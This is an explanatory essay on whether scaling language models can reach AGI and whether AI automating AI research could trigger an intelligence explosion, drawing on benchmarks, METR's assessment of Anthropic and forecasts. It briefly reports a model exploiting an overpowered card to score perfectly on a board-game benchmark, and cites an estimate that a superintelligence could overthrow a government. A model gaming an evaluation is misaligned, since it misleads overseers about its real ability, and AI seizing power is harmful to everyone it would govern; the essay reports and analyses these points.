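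Individual critics have made more specific arguments, and these are easier to test:

| What models are said to lack | Prominent critics | State of the gap in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the physical world | Yann LeCun | Narrowed for vision, less clear for physical action |
| Learning from few examples | François Chollet, Ilya Sutskever | Nearly closed on Chollet's tests, but training still takes vast amounts of data |
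| Learning from experience after training | Richard Sutton, Dwarkesh Patel | Mostly remains |
| Reliable reasoning | Gary Marcus | Much narrower, especially for text |
| Judgement where feedback is slow or unclear | Sayash Kapoor | Remains, though perhaps shrinking |

### Understanding the physical world

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. In 2024 he compared how much data a child and a language model receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, the child has received about 10^15 bytes through the eyes alone. A large language model of the time trained on about 10^13 tokens, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, which is 50 times less.

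LeCun also objects to the way these models learn. A system that tries to predict every pixel of a video wastes effort on unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. He proposes training networks to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next. A robot could then use this "world model" to compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

Tests of vision partly check LeCun's argument. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions, and the strictest score is the chance that a model answers every version in a group correctly four times.

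About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

Longer reasoning did little to improve performance on vision. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. This fits LeCun's view that thinking in words can't make up for what a model fails to see.

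But newer models are much better at vision. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a strict score of 30.5% on vision, and its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 62.4%. OpenAI's score rose from 73.9% with GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra came out. Both companies made these gains without abandoning language models.

But seeing a scene correctly is only part of what LeCun means. Only 16 of the 544 questions concern common sense about the physical world, and none requires a model to control a body. Robots still lag behind, though in the debate with Kokotajlo that Patel published, Erdil predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. An AI could match people at nearly all cognitive tasks without this skill, but not if it also failed to foresee the physical consequences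 of a plan.

### Learning from few examples

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that a high score on a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can achieve it with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows. His ARC-AGI tests therefore use puzzles that are new to the system and require little prior knowledge.

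Models did badly on each version at first and then improved quickly. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results that the ARC Prize Foundation published on 4 December:

| Test | Earlier result | Best result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 5%, GPT-4o (2024) | At least 87.5%, which o3 reached in 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles) | 24.03%, winner of the 2025 competition | 91.25%, winner of the 2026 competition |
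| ARC-AGI-3 (games), standard harness | 0.51%, best model in March 2026 | 81.2%, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (games), developer's own harness | No comparable result | 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra |

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come closest to what Chollet wanted to measure, because the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It then compared Astra with the typical person who completed each level. With OpenAI's own features for preserving its reasoning, Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than that person.

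Part of the rise came from better software around the models. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. With this software, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. Some of that gain came from replaying low-scoring games and keeping the better result, but the model had clearly been capable of much more than its original score reflected.

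These results count against the claim that language models can't learn an unfamiliar task from a few attempts. They are weaker evidence for scaling, because Zeng and colleagues did not change the model, and a model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, less than 1/2,000 as many as GPT-3, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. Chollet's approach was always to look for tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, and to conclude that AGI has arrived only when such tasks become impossible to find. New tests are part of that approach, though supporters of scaling may fairly complain that the critics keep moving the goalposts.

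In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the broader criticism that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and later has the better career. Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and thought the field was returning to an age of research.

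ARC-AGI measures how quickly a model learns after training, so it does not settle this question. Training still takes enormous amounts of data. By the age of 13, a child may have heard about 100 million words, while Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, 14,000 times as many.

LeCun and Sutskever partly disagree about how efficiently people learn. If LeCun is right that a child takes in more data than a language model, people may not be such efficient learners, and training on much more video could be a natural way to scale. But people who have been blind from birth grow up just as intelligent without that visual data, which suggests that the human brain does learn more from less data.

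Developers may not need a model that learns from as little data as a person does. If a model trained on trillions of tokens can then pick up new tasks as quickly as a person, its inefficient training matters mainly because it costs more. The inefficiency is a more serious obstacle in fields with little data.

### Learning from experience after training

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models are the wrong starting point. Supporters of scaling often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods that make use of more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. But in an interview with Patel in September 2025, Sutton objected that language models learn to imitate what people write, rather than pursuing a goal in the world, seeing whether they succeeded and adjusting, as even a squirrel does. When developers release a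 model, its parameters normally stop changing, so it can't learn on the job.

Patel made the same criticism from a user's point of view in a June 2025 essay. He compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake, then giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. The notes might become very detailed, but no one would learn to play well from them.

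Epoch AI built a test of this ability called EBR-bench. Models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness, and may take notes between attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the researchers chose an obscure game so that models would be unlikely to have memorised it. The game also consists almost entirely of cards, so poor spatial reasoning should not hold models back much.

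Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found little evidence of learning. The leading models did not improve over 30 playthroughs and remained far below expert human players.

GPT-6 Astra later scored perfectly on more than half of its attempts. But Epoch AI reported in October that it did this by exploiting one overpowered card, which the researchers have since banned. Finding the card was clever, but a model can do that without getting better through practice.

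This kind of learning is different from progress between one model and the next. On another Epoch AI benchmark, which uses the card game Slay the Spire, leading models went within months from barely winning to winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting. Those gains came with new models, so they don't show that a model learned on the job.

The best evidence on the other side comes from ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, which gives agents long tasks with plenty of feedback, such as test failures and experimental results. Average performance rose along a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time spent on the tasks. Newer models learned faster, and the speed of learning appeared to double about every three months.

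Models can therefore learn during a long task when feedback is frequent and they can still refer to what happened earlier. EBR-bench is harder because a model must work out which of its many decisions mattered, and then write notes that will help in the next game. Better notes and longer contexts may be enough for many jobs, but they seem less suited to skills that are hard to put into words, which was the point of Patel's saxophone example.

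In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work and that people have just been slow to use it. Of the five gaps, the learning gap looks most likely to need a new method, because a larger model's parameters are as fixed as a smaller one's.

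### Reliable reasoning

Marcus has argued for more than two decades that neural networks learn which patterns go together without properly learning the rules behind them. They can therefore seem to understand something but fail when a problem differs slightly from those they trained on. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus proposed combining neural networks with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules consistently.

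Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam to find failures of this kind. They wrote questions that seemed absurdly easy and kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then wrote slightly altered versions of each question, and removed a question and its variants if fewer than three of four people could answer the original.

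The new models answered each version six times. The best five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average strict score was 85.8%. Small error rates greatly reduce the strict score. If a model answers three versions perfectly and gets the fourth right five times out of six, its average accuracy is 96%. Its strict score for that group is only 33%, the chance that four of the six attempts at the fourth version, chosen at random, would all be correct.

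GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single attempts and a strict score of 92.4%. It got a few questions wrong almost every time and nearly all the others right every time. If its mistakes had been spread randomly over all the questions, its strict score would have been about 70%. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it answered inconsistently.

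Some of the blind spots are very narrow. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. There were 78 wrong answers on that version, compared with 11 on the other three combined. Kelly and colleagues point out that a model that lacked the necessary ability would usually fail several versions, and most failures did not follow that pattern. Marcus could reply that someone who had really learned the rule would not fail just one version.

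A smaller set of mistakes, 8% of the wrong answers, closely matches Marcus's theory. In these, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle, overlooking a detail the researchers had changed. But the best models rarely made mistakes when following rules in text. Astra's strict score on mathematics and symbol manipulation was 98.3%, and the smallest models made most of the mistakes in simple text procedures.

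People also made mistakes. Without tools, they answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final test correctly. The researchers did not ask the same people to repeat questions or try the altered versions, so the human strict score is unknown. If people made independent mistakes at that rate, it would be about 21%, though they would probably take more care over work that mattered.

The gap in reliability has therefore become much smaller, at least for short text questions. It shrank quickly during 2026, when a single update raised the strict score of Anthropic's Fable models from 49.7% to 73.7%. None of this required models to contain the explicit symbolic systems that Marcus recommends. The reasoning that models write out before answering may serve some of the same purpose, since disabling it cut the strict score of the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash from 44.7% to 8.0%.

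### Producing new results

A related criticism is that a system trained on human writing can only recombine what people already know. Mathematics is a clear test of this, because a proof of an open problem can't be in the training data and a computer can often check the proof.

Language models passed this test repeatedly in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. In October, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that this took 88 hours. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

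It now seems clear that language models can produce important new results. But a proof answers a question that somebody has already asked. Patel cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees hardly any sign so far that AI can pose important questions or open up major new areas of mathematics. Patel agrees that progress has been fastest where results are easy to check, such as finding counterexamples. He replies that models can evidently achieve a great deal without the ability Ord describes, since they solved a Millennium Prize problem without it.

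Inventing a new concept is also much harder to reward during training than writing a proof, which a program can check as soon as the model finishes it. In an interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, discussed the problem that it can take a century to verify that a conceptual breakthrough was worthwhile.

### Judgement without quick feedback

This difference matters for many other kinds of work. Reinforcement learning works best when feedback is quick and accurate. It may take years to learn whether a choice of research topic or business strategy was good or bad, and people may still disagree about why.

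In November 2026, METR added tasks of this kind to the measurements described by Kinniment and colleagues. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reported that METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

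In *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) replies that being worse at something is different from improving slowly. He argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that ease of checking is a matter of degree. Developers can still use the usual training methods when feedback is slow, although training takes longer. Models also apply some of what they learn from mathematics and coding to other tasks.

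Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. METR's results don't contradict him, because they compare models with people at a single point in time and can't show how fast the gap is closing. But they do show that in late 2026 models still lacked judgement that AGI would need under most definitions. Even if a system writes the code for an evaluation well, it doesn't match a skilled researcher if it can't tell which evaluation would be useful.

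### Can scaling close the remaining gaps?

Current failures alone don't show that scaling can't succeed. LeCun offered a more general argument for that conclusion in 2023, using the same arithmetic as the ten-token answer. If a model has a small chance e of going wrong at each token, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls towards zero as answers get longer.

The formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. On Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Neon used almost 10,000 reasoning tokens on average and was right 96.8% of the time. If every mistake had ruined the answer, the model could have made only about one mistake per 300,000 tokens. It more likely made mistakes and then fixed them, so the formula doesn't set the limit that LeCun thought it did.

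Sutton's argument about fixed parameters is stronger. Developers do use current models with fixed parameters, and more pretraining would not change that. But this does not prove that models need to update their parameters to learn on the job. Notes, longer contexts and frequent retraining might achieve much the same thing, though no one yet knows their limits.

The argument from missing feedback is also inconclusive. Reinforcement learning can't begin if a model never succeeds, but a larger or better pretrained model is more likely to succeed occasionally. People can also grade work that a program can't, though this is slower and more expensive.

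On the other hand, a gap can close for reasons other than scale. Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon had a higher strict score on Humanity's First Exam than the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon (85.8% against 80.5%). Changes to the software alone greatly raised the ARC-AGI-3 scores. These improvements involved new practical ideas, but none looks like the new theory of intelligence that the most sceptical researchers say AGI requires.

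### The positions of Altman, Hassabis and Patel

Altman said at the Cambridge Union in November 2023 that AGI needs another breakthrough, and people still quote him on this. An audience member had asked whether improving language models would be enough. Altman answered that developers could still make a lot of progress with them, but that he did not think this would lead to AGI. In his view, a superintelligence should be able to discover new physics, and a system that learned to copy human writing would not be able to do that.

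This remark is easy to confuse with one Altman made two months later at the World Economic Forum in Davos, that AI's future depended on a breakthrough in energy. The Cambridge remark predates reasoning models, which learn from checked answers as well as from human writing. Altman may have considered this way of learning the missing breakthrough, or part of it. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and on a podcast in July 2026 he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", as quoted in Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026). His 2023 remark is therefore poor evidence of what he believes now.

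Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in late 2025 that the company put about half its effort into scaling and half into innovation, and that AGI would probably need both. He thought scaling would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it, but that one or two more major breakthroughs could be necessary. His view fits the history of reasoning training, which needed both a new method and a large model to apply it to. But splitting effort evenly is also a sensible hedge for a company, so the split is weak evidence about how large the missing ideas are.

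Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in November, and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. An important reason was the speed of progress in mathematics.

Patel argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work and can test them by experiment. He adds that deep learning has advanced for 15 years without needing much new theory. He gives the example of the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented two years earlier, since many researchers had already recognised the value of attention, its central mechanism.

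If most breakthroughs are new combinations of existing ideas, models that are good at connecting ideas and testing them persistently could find many more. Patel still thinks models lack basic learning abilities and has not concluded that scaling will fix everything, but he expects AI to speed up the research that could provide those abilities. AGI may therefore need new ideas and still be close. The main reason for doubt is that research also requires choosing which questions to ask, and METR's evaluation-design task suggests that models were still bad at this in November.

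## Could AI that does AI research turn steady progress into a jump?

It could, if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder. By November 2026 there was fairly good evidence that AI had sped up progress at one leading company. It is much less clear whether that speed-up will keep growing by itself.

A model good enough at AI research could speed up work on its successor, which could then speed up work on the next, so no single scale-up would have to produce AGI. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* uses the phrase to mean years of AI progress compressed into months or less. It points out that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, while developers could run enough copies of an AI researcher to do the work of millions more.

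### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the argument into a formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving an AI, whether by people or by the AI itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. Progress speeds up when optimisation power grows faster than recalcitrance.

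Bostrom used the word "takeoff" for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which far exceeds people at nearly everything. He distinguished three speeds:

- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years.
- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days.

He thought a slow takeoff was the least likely. All three takeoffs begin once AI has reached human level, so strictly they describe what comes after AGI. But AI could do much of the work in AI research before it matches people at everything else, because that work involves a lot of coding and many experiments that a computer can score. So the same feedback could also speed up progress toward AGI.

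Suppose a company's researchers can make one point of progress a month on their own. Suppose also that AI at first adds a tenth of a point a month, and that its contribution doubles with every 10 points gained.

| Points gained | AI's contribution (researchers = 1) | Months needed if difficulty stays the same | Months needed if difficulty doubles every 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
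| 10 to 20 | 0.2 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| 20 to 30 | 0.4 | 7.1 | 28.6 |
| 30 to 40 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 44.4 |
| 40 to 50 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 61.5 |
| 50 to 60 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 76.2 |
| 60 to 70 | 6.4 | 1.4 | 86.5 |
| 70 to 80 | 12.8 | 0.7 | 92.8 |

If difficulty stays the same, the first 40 points take 30 months and the next 40 take only 8. AI's contribution grows by the same factor at every step, so nothing sudden happens inside the company. But if the company released models after 22, 30 and 38 months, they would score about 26, 40 and 74, and the last would look like a jump to anyone who saw only the releases.

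If difficulty doubles as well, each step takes longer than the one before. By the end, AI does more than 90% of the work, yet progress is about ten times slower than when people did nearly all of it. So AI doing most of the research does not by itself imply a jump.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one. If they are greater than one, doubling the total research effort to date more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, and progress can accelerate even if the developer gets no more chips.

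### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published an assessment of research at Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and use of AI.

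The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

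METR also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports what two of the researchers told METR. One said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

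Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions included the details of possible bottlenecks.

Some outsiders have asked whether the public data show a faster pace or just one jump. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to maintain that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and the pace was otherwise unchanged, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at released models could argue this. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well.

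The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused the speed-up in AI progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that the industry's speed-up that year came mainly from OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when it did so by about the same factor. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

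This explanation fits METR's lower figure for all developers, since the others would have sped up before October 2025. It also fits the industry-wide trend, which changed once in 2024 and has been fairly steady since. The public has good reason to believe that Anthropic sped up, but METR's view that AI is the main cause now rests largely on redacted evidence, so the public mostly has to trust METR about the cause.

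### From doubled progress to researchers who work ten times as fast

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The calculation makes four assumptions:

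1. AI has roughly doubled the pace of overall progress at Anthropic.
2. Overall progress is the product of training compute and compute multipliers (savings from better methods), and training compute is growing no faster than before. The whole speed-up must then come from better methods, which would have to arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
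3. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computation for experiments, and the two matter about equally. If only labour has sped up, it must have done so by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
4. Ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, so a speed-up that was enough to double the pace at first would not keep it doubled for months. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10.

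To check the second step, suppose compute and better methods each contributed one unit of progress a year. To double, the total must rise from two units to four. Compute still contributes one, so better methods must contribute three, or three times as much as before. If methods had contributed two units to begin with, doubling the total from three to six would require five from methods, or 2.5 times as much.

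The third step uses a standard formula from economics called a Cobb-Douglas function. With equal weights, it is

pace of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute)

The result depends heavily on those weights. For better methods to arrive 2.5 times as fast, labour has to speed up about sixfold if the weights are equal, about fourfold if labour has 70% of the weight, and 21-fold if it has 30%. The result also depends on the starting point. With METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 instead of a doubling, the first three steps give a speed-up of only about 3.

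A tenfold speed-up would do more than giving each researcher nine assistants, because ten people seldom get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a test for such claims: AI has sped a company up fourfold if the company would be just as happy with no AI and staff who could do everything, including holding meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research thought that Anthropic was very unlikely to have reached even that level when Mythos Preview came out.

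Other evidence on the researchers' speed varies widely. Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treated these emoji polls as very loose evidence. In an earlier survey, METR (2026) found that the median participant thought AI had tripled their speed and multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2.

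Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic thinks their productivity almost certainly rose by less than that. Kwa (2026) calculated that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with these assumptions.

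Cotra's figure of 10 is therefore plausible but far from established. The reasoning behind it is more useful than the number because it shows that overall progress speeds up much less than researchers do. Under the same formula, if AI made researchers 100 times as fast, methods would improve 10 times as fast, or less if ideas were getting harder to find.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Computation for experiments is expensive, so AI could also help by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill on eight open-ended tasks like those in advanced AI research. The model under test designs an experiment, and a separate coding agent carries it out and reports the result. The model then draws conclusions and designs the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours on an H100 chip or 120 hours have passed. The coding agent is the same for every model, so a model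 can't do better just by being a better programmer.

Sherburn compared 20 models with 24 human experts. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best expert attempt was the standard. A model that reaches the same score with half the experimental compute counts as twice as good. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the human standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

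This matters for the feedback argument because choosing experiments twice as well is like having twice the compute to run them. By the formula above, Opus 5.5's advantage would speed up the discovery of better methods by about 50% (the square root of 2.3 is about 1.5), with no increase in labour. Real research would gain less if the best human experts already chose some experiments better than the model would.

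By this measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. But Sherburn found no change in the trend in the models' final scores. Both results can be right. If scores rise very slowly near the top of a task's range, a person may need several times as much compute to match a slightly better score, so steady gains in score would produce accelerating gains in efficiency.

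TasteVal also covers only part of research taste, which Sherburn defines as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The benchmark supplies the problem, but choosing one is closer to the judgement that models still lacked on METR's evaluation-design task.

### Why the feedback may be too weak

Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), published before METR's assessment, makes a detailed case against an intelligence explosion. Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but estimates that the feedback would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

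In a simple model, AI improves by 10 points and then speeds up research enough to bring another one or two. Those points bring a still smaller gain, and so on, until the effect dies out at a total of between about 11 and 12.5 points. For the feedback to sustain itself, the first 10 points would have to bring at least another 10.

Smith (2026) summarises Naam's reasons in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the last, and faster progress would need exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. METR's assessment has since weakened this point, but only for Anthropic.

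Erdil is also sceptical, though less so. In the debate Patel published in November, he said his main disagreement with Kokotajlo was over a "software-only singularity". In that scenario, AI makes ever better use of a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data, and might bring ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect this and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years.

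Kokotajlo expects companies to fully automate AI research soon, most likely in 2027. He thinks progress will then probably accelerate a great deal, and that weaknesses such as learning inefficiently from data will disappear fairly quickly. The AI researcher Paul Christiano is also more worried than Erdil. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano puts the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, unless developers slow down.

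The disagreement comes down to three possible obstacles.

#### Limited compute and training time

Researchers have to test their ideas, and AI that writes an experiment in minutes may still wait days for it to run. How much this matters depends on whether extra labour can make up for scarce compute. Cotra's formula assumes that it partly can. A stricter assumption is that half of all research time goes on running experiments and that nothing can shorten it:

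| Speed-up of researchers' labour | Speed-up of research in Cotra's formula | Speed-up if half the time is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 2.0 |

The two assumptions give similar results at first and then diverge. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's speed-up rules out the strictest views of this kind, because labour seems to have doubled the pace without a matching increase in compute. But compute could still limit progress later, which Davidson always considered more plausible.

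Some ideas may also work only at larger scale, as the transformer's growing advantage suggests. If researchers can discover or use them only by training bigger models, AI can't find or use them faster than companies can install chips. Training time also limits progress. If pretraining takes three months, a company that does everything else instantly can pretrain only four successive generations a year. It could improve an existing model through post-training in the meantime, as OpenAI did with its early reasoning models.

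*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR nonetheless found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the sceptics, although the redactions make it hard to know how strongly.

#### Ideas that get harder to find

According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more resources than the one before. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

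Rising costs don't rule out a jump, since under Bostrom's formula progress speeds up if effort grows faster than difficulty. Davidson therefore divides the feedback into three stages: better AI has to produce more research labour, the labour has to increase total research effort, and the effort has to produce better AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings show that the first stage is much stronger than he had thought, but provide less evidence about the other two. He sees them as evidence for accelerating progress but thinks it "could go either way".

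If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's speed-up came from reasoning training, then AI contributed less labour than METR thinks, but research produced more progress than expected. Davidson notes that anyone who accepts that progress sped up has to raise their estimate for at least one of the stages.

#### Slow tests in the real world

Even a very fast AI researcher needs to know whether a new model is better. Cindy Wu argued on X that much of the difficulty lies in turning vague goals into measurements that a model can't game. Patel replies that good measurements already exist, such as the loss on unseen text, how fast a model masters a new video game and how many open mathematics problems it solves. He adds that general improvements tend to show up on many measures at once. The transformer, for example, was invented for translation but turned out to work well for many other tasks.

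Patel's examples are all tasks that a computer can mark, and they leave out much of the work that AGI would have to do. A company can't quickly test whether its model would manage a two-year project well. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discussed everyday tasks such as shopping and planning a wedding. Narayanan said he had seen nothing to suggest that more compute alone could make AI agents reliable. If reliability requires experience of real use, AI could improve quickly in mathematics and programming but much more slowly at ordinary jobs.

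This objection is the hardest to test with current evidence, because METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The objection makes a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, over minutes, hours or days, look very unlikely from today's systems, though a moderate one, over months or years, remains possible. It does not rule out AGI by this route, since an AI doing research might discover a method of learning that needs much less real-world feedback.

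### Would it be scaling or new ideas?

A jump by this route would come from both scaling and new ideas. The immediate cause would be new ideas found by AI, or by people working with it, because training compute growing at its old rate could not explain why progress had become several times faster. People who say that AGI needs new ideas would therefore be right in one sense, but they would be wrong to conclude that it must be far off because people find such ideas slowly.

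Scaling would still have helped make such a jump possible, as it did for reasoning training. The models doing the research would have been trained in very large runs. More chips would also let a company run more AI researchers and more experiments.

How much credit each deserves would depend on what the AI found. Thousands of small savings from better data and tuning would look like ordinary progress, only faster, and supporters of scaling could reasonably claim credit for them. A way for models to keep learning after training would be closer to the missing insight that Bostrom described in 2025. He had suggested in his book that if the lack of one such insight held AI back for a long time, finding it might take AI from below human level to far above it.

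In the scenario Bostrom described to UnHerd, the larger model itself might have been AGI. If AI does the research, a model well short of AGI could start the jump. But the jump would take at least several rounds of improvement, during which the developer could see its own progress speeding up.

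## Could a jump be seen coming?

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that large language models are hard to govern because their loss is predictable but their particular abilities are not. A company can be fairly confident that a larger model will be better overall, which gives it good reason to build one even though it can't know what the consequences will be.

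Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than a single day. One of their examples was a family of Google models that wrote computer programs. The share of programs that worked barely changed over a hundredfold increase in model size, then rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled to 138 billion parameters.

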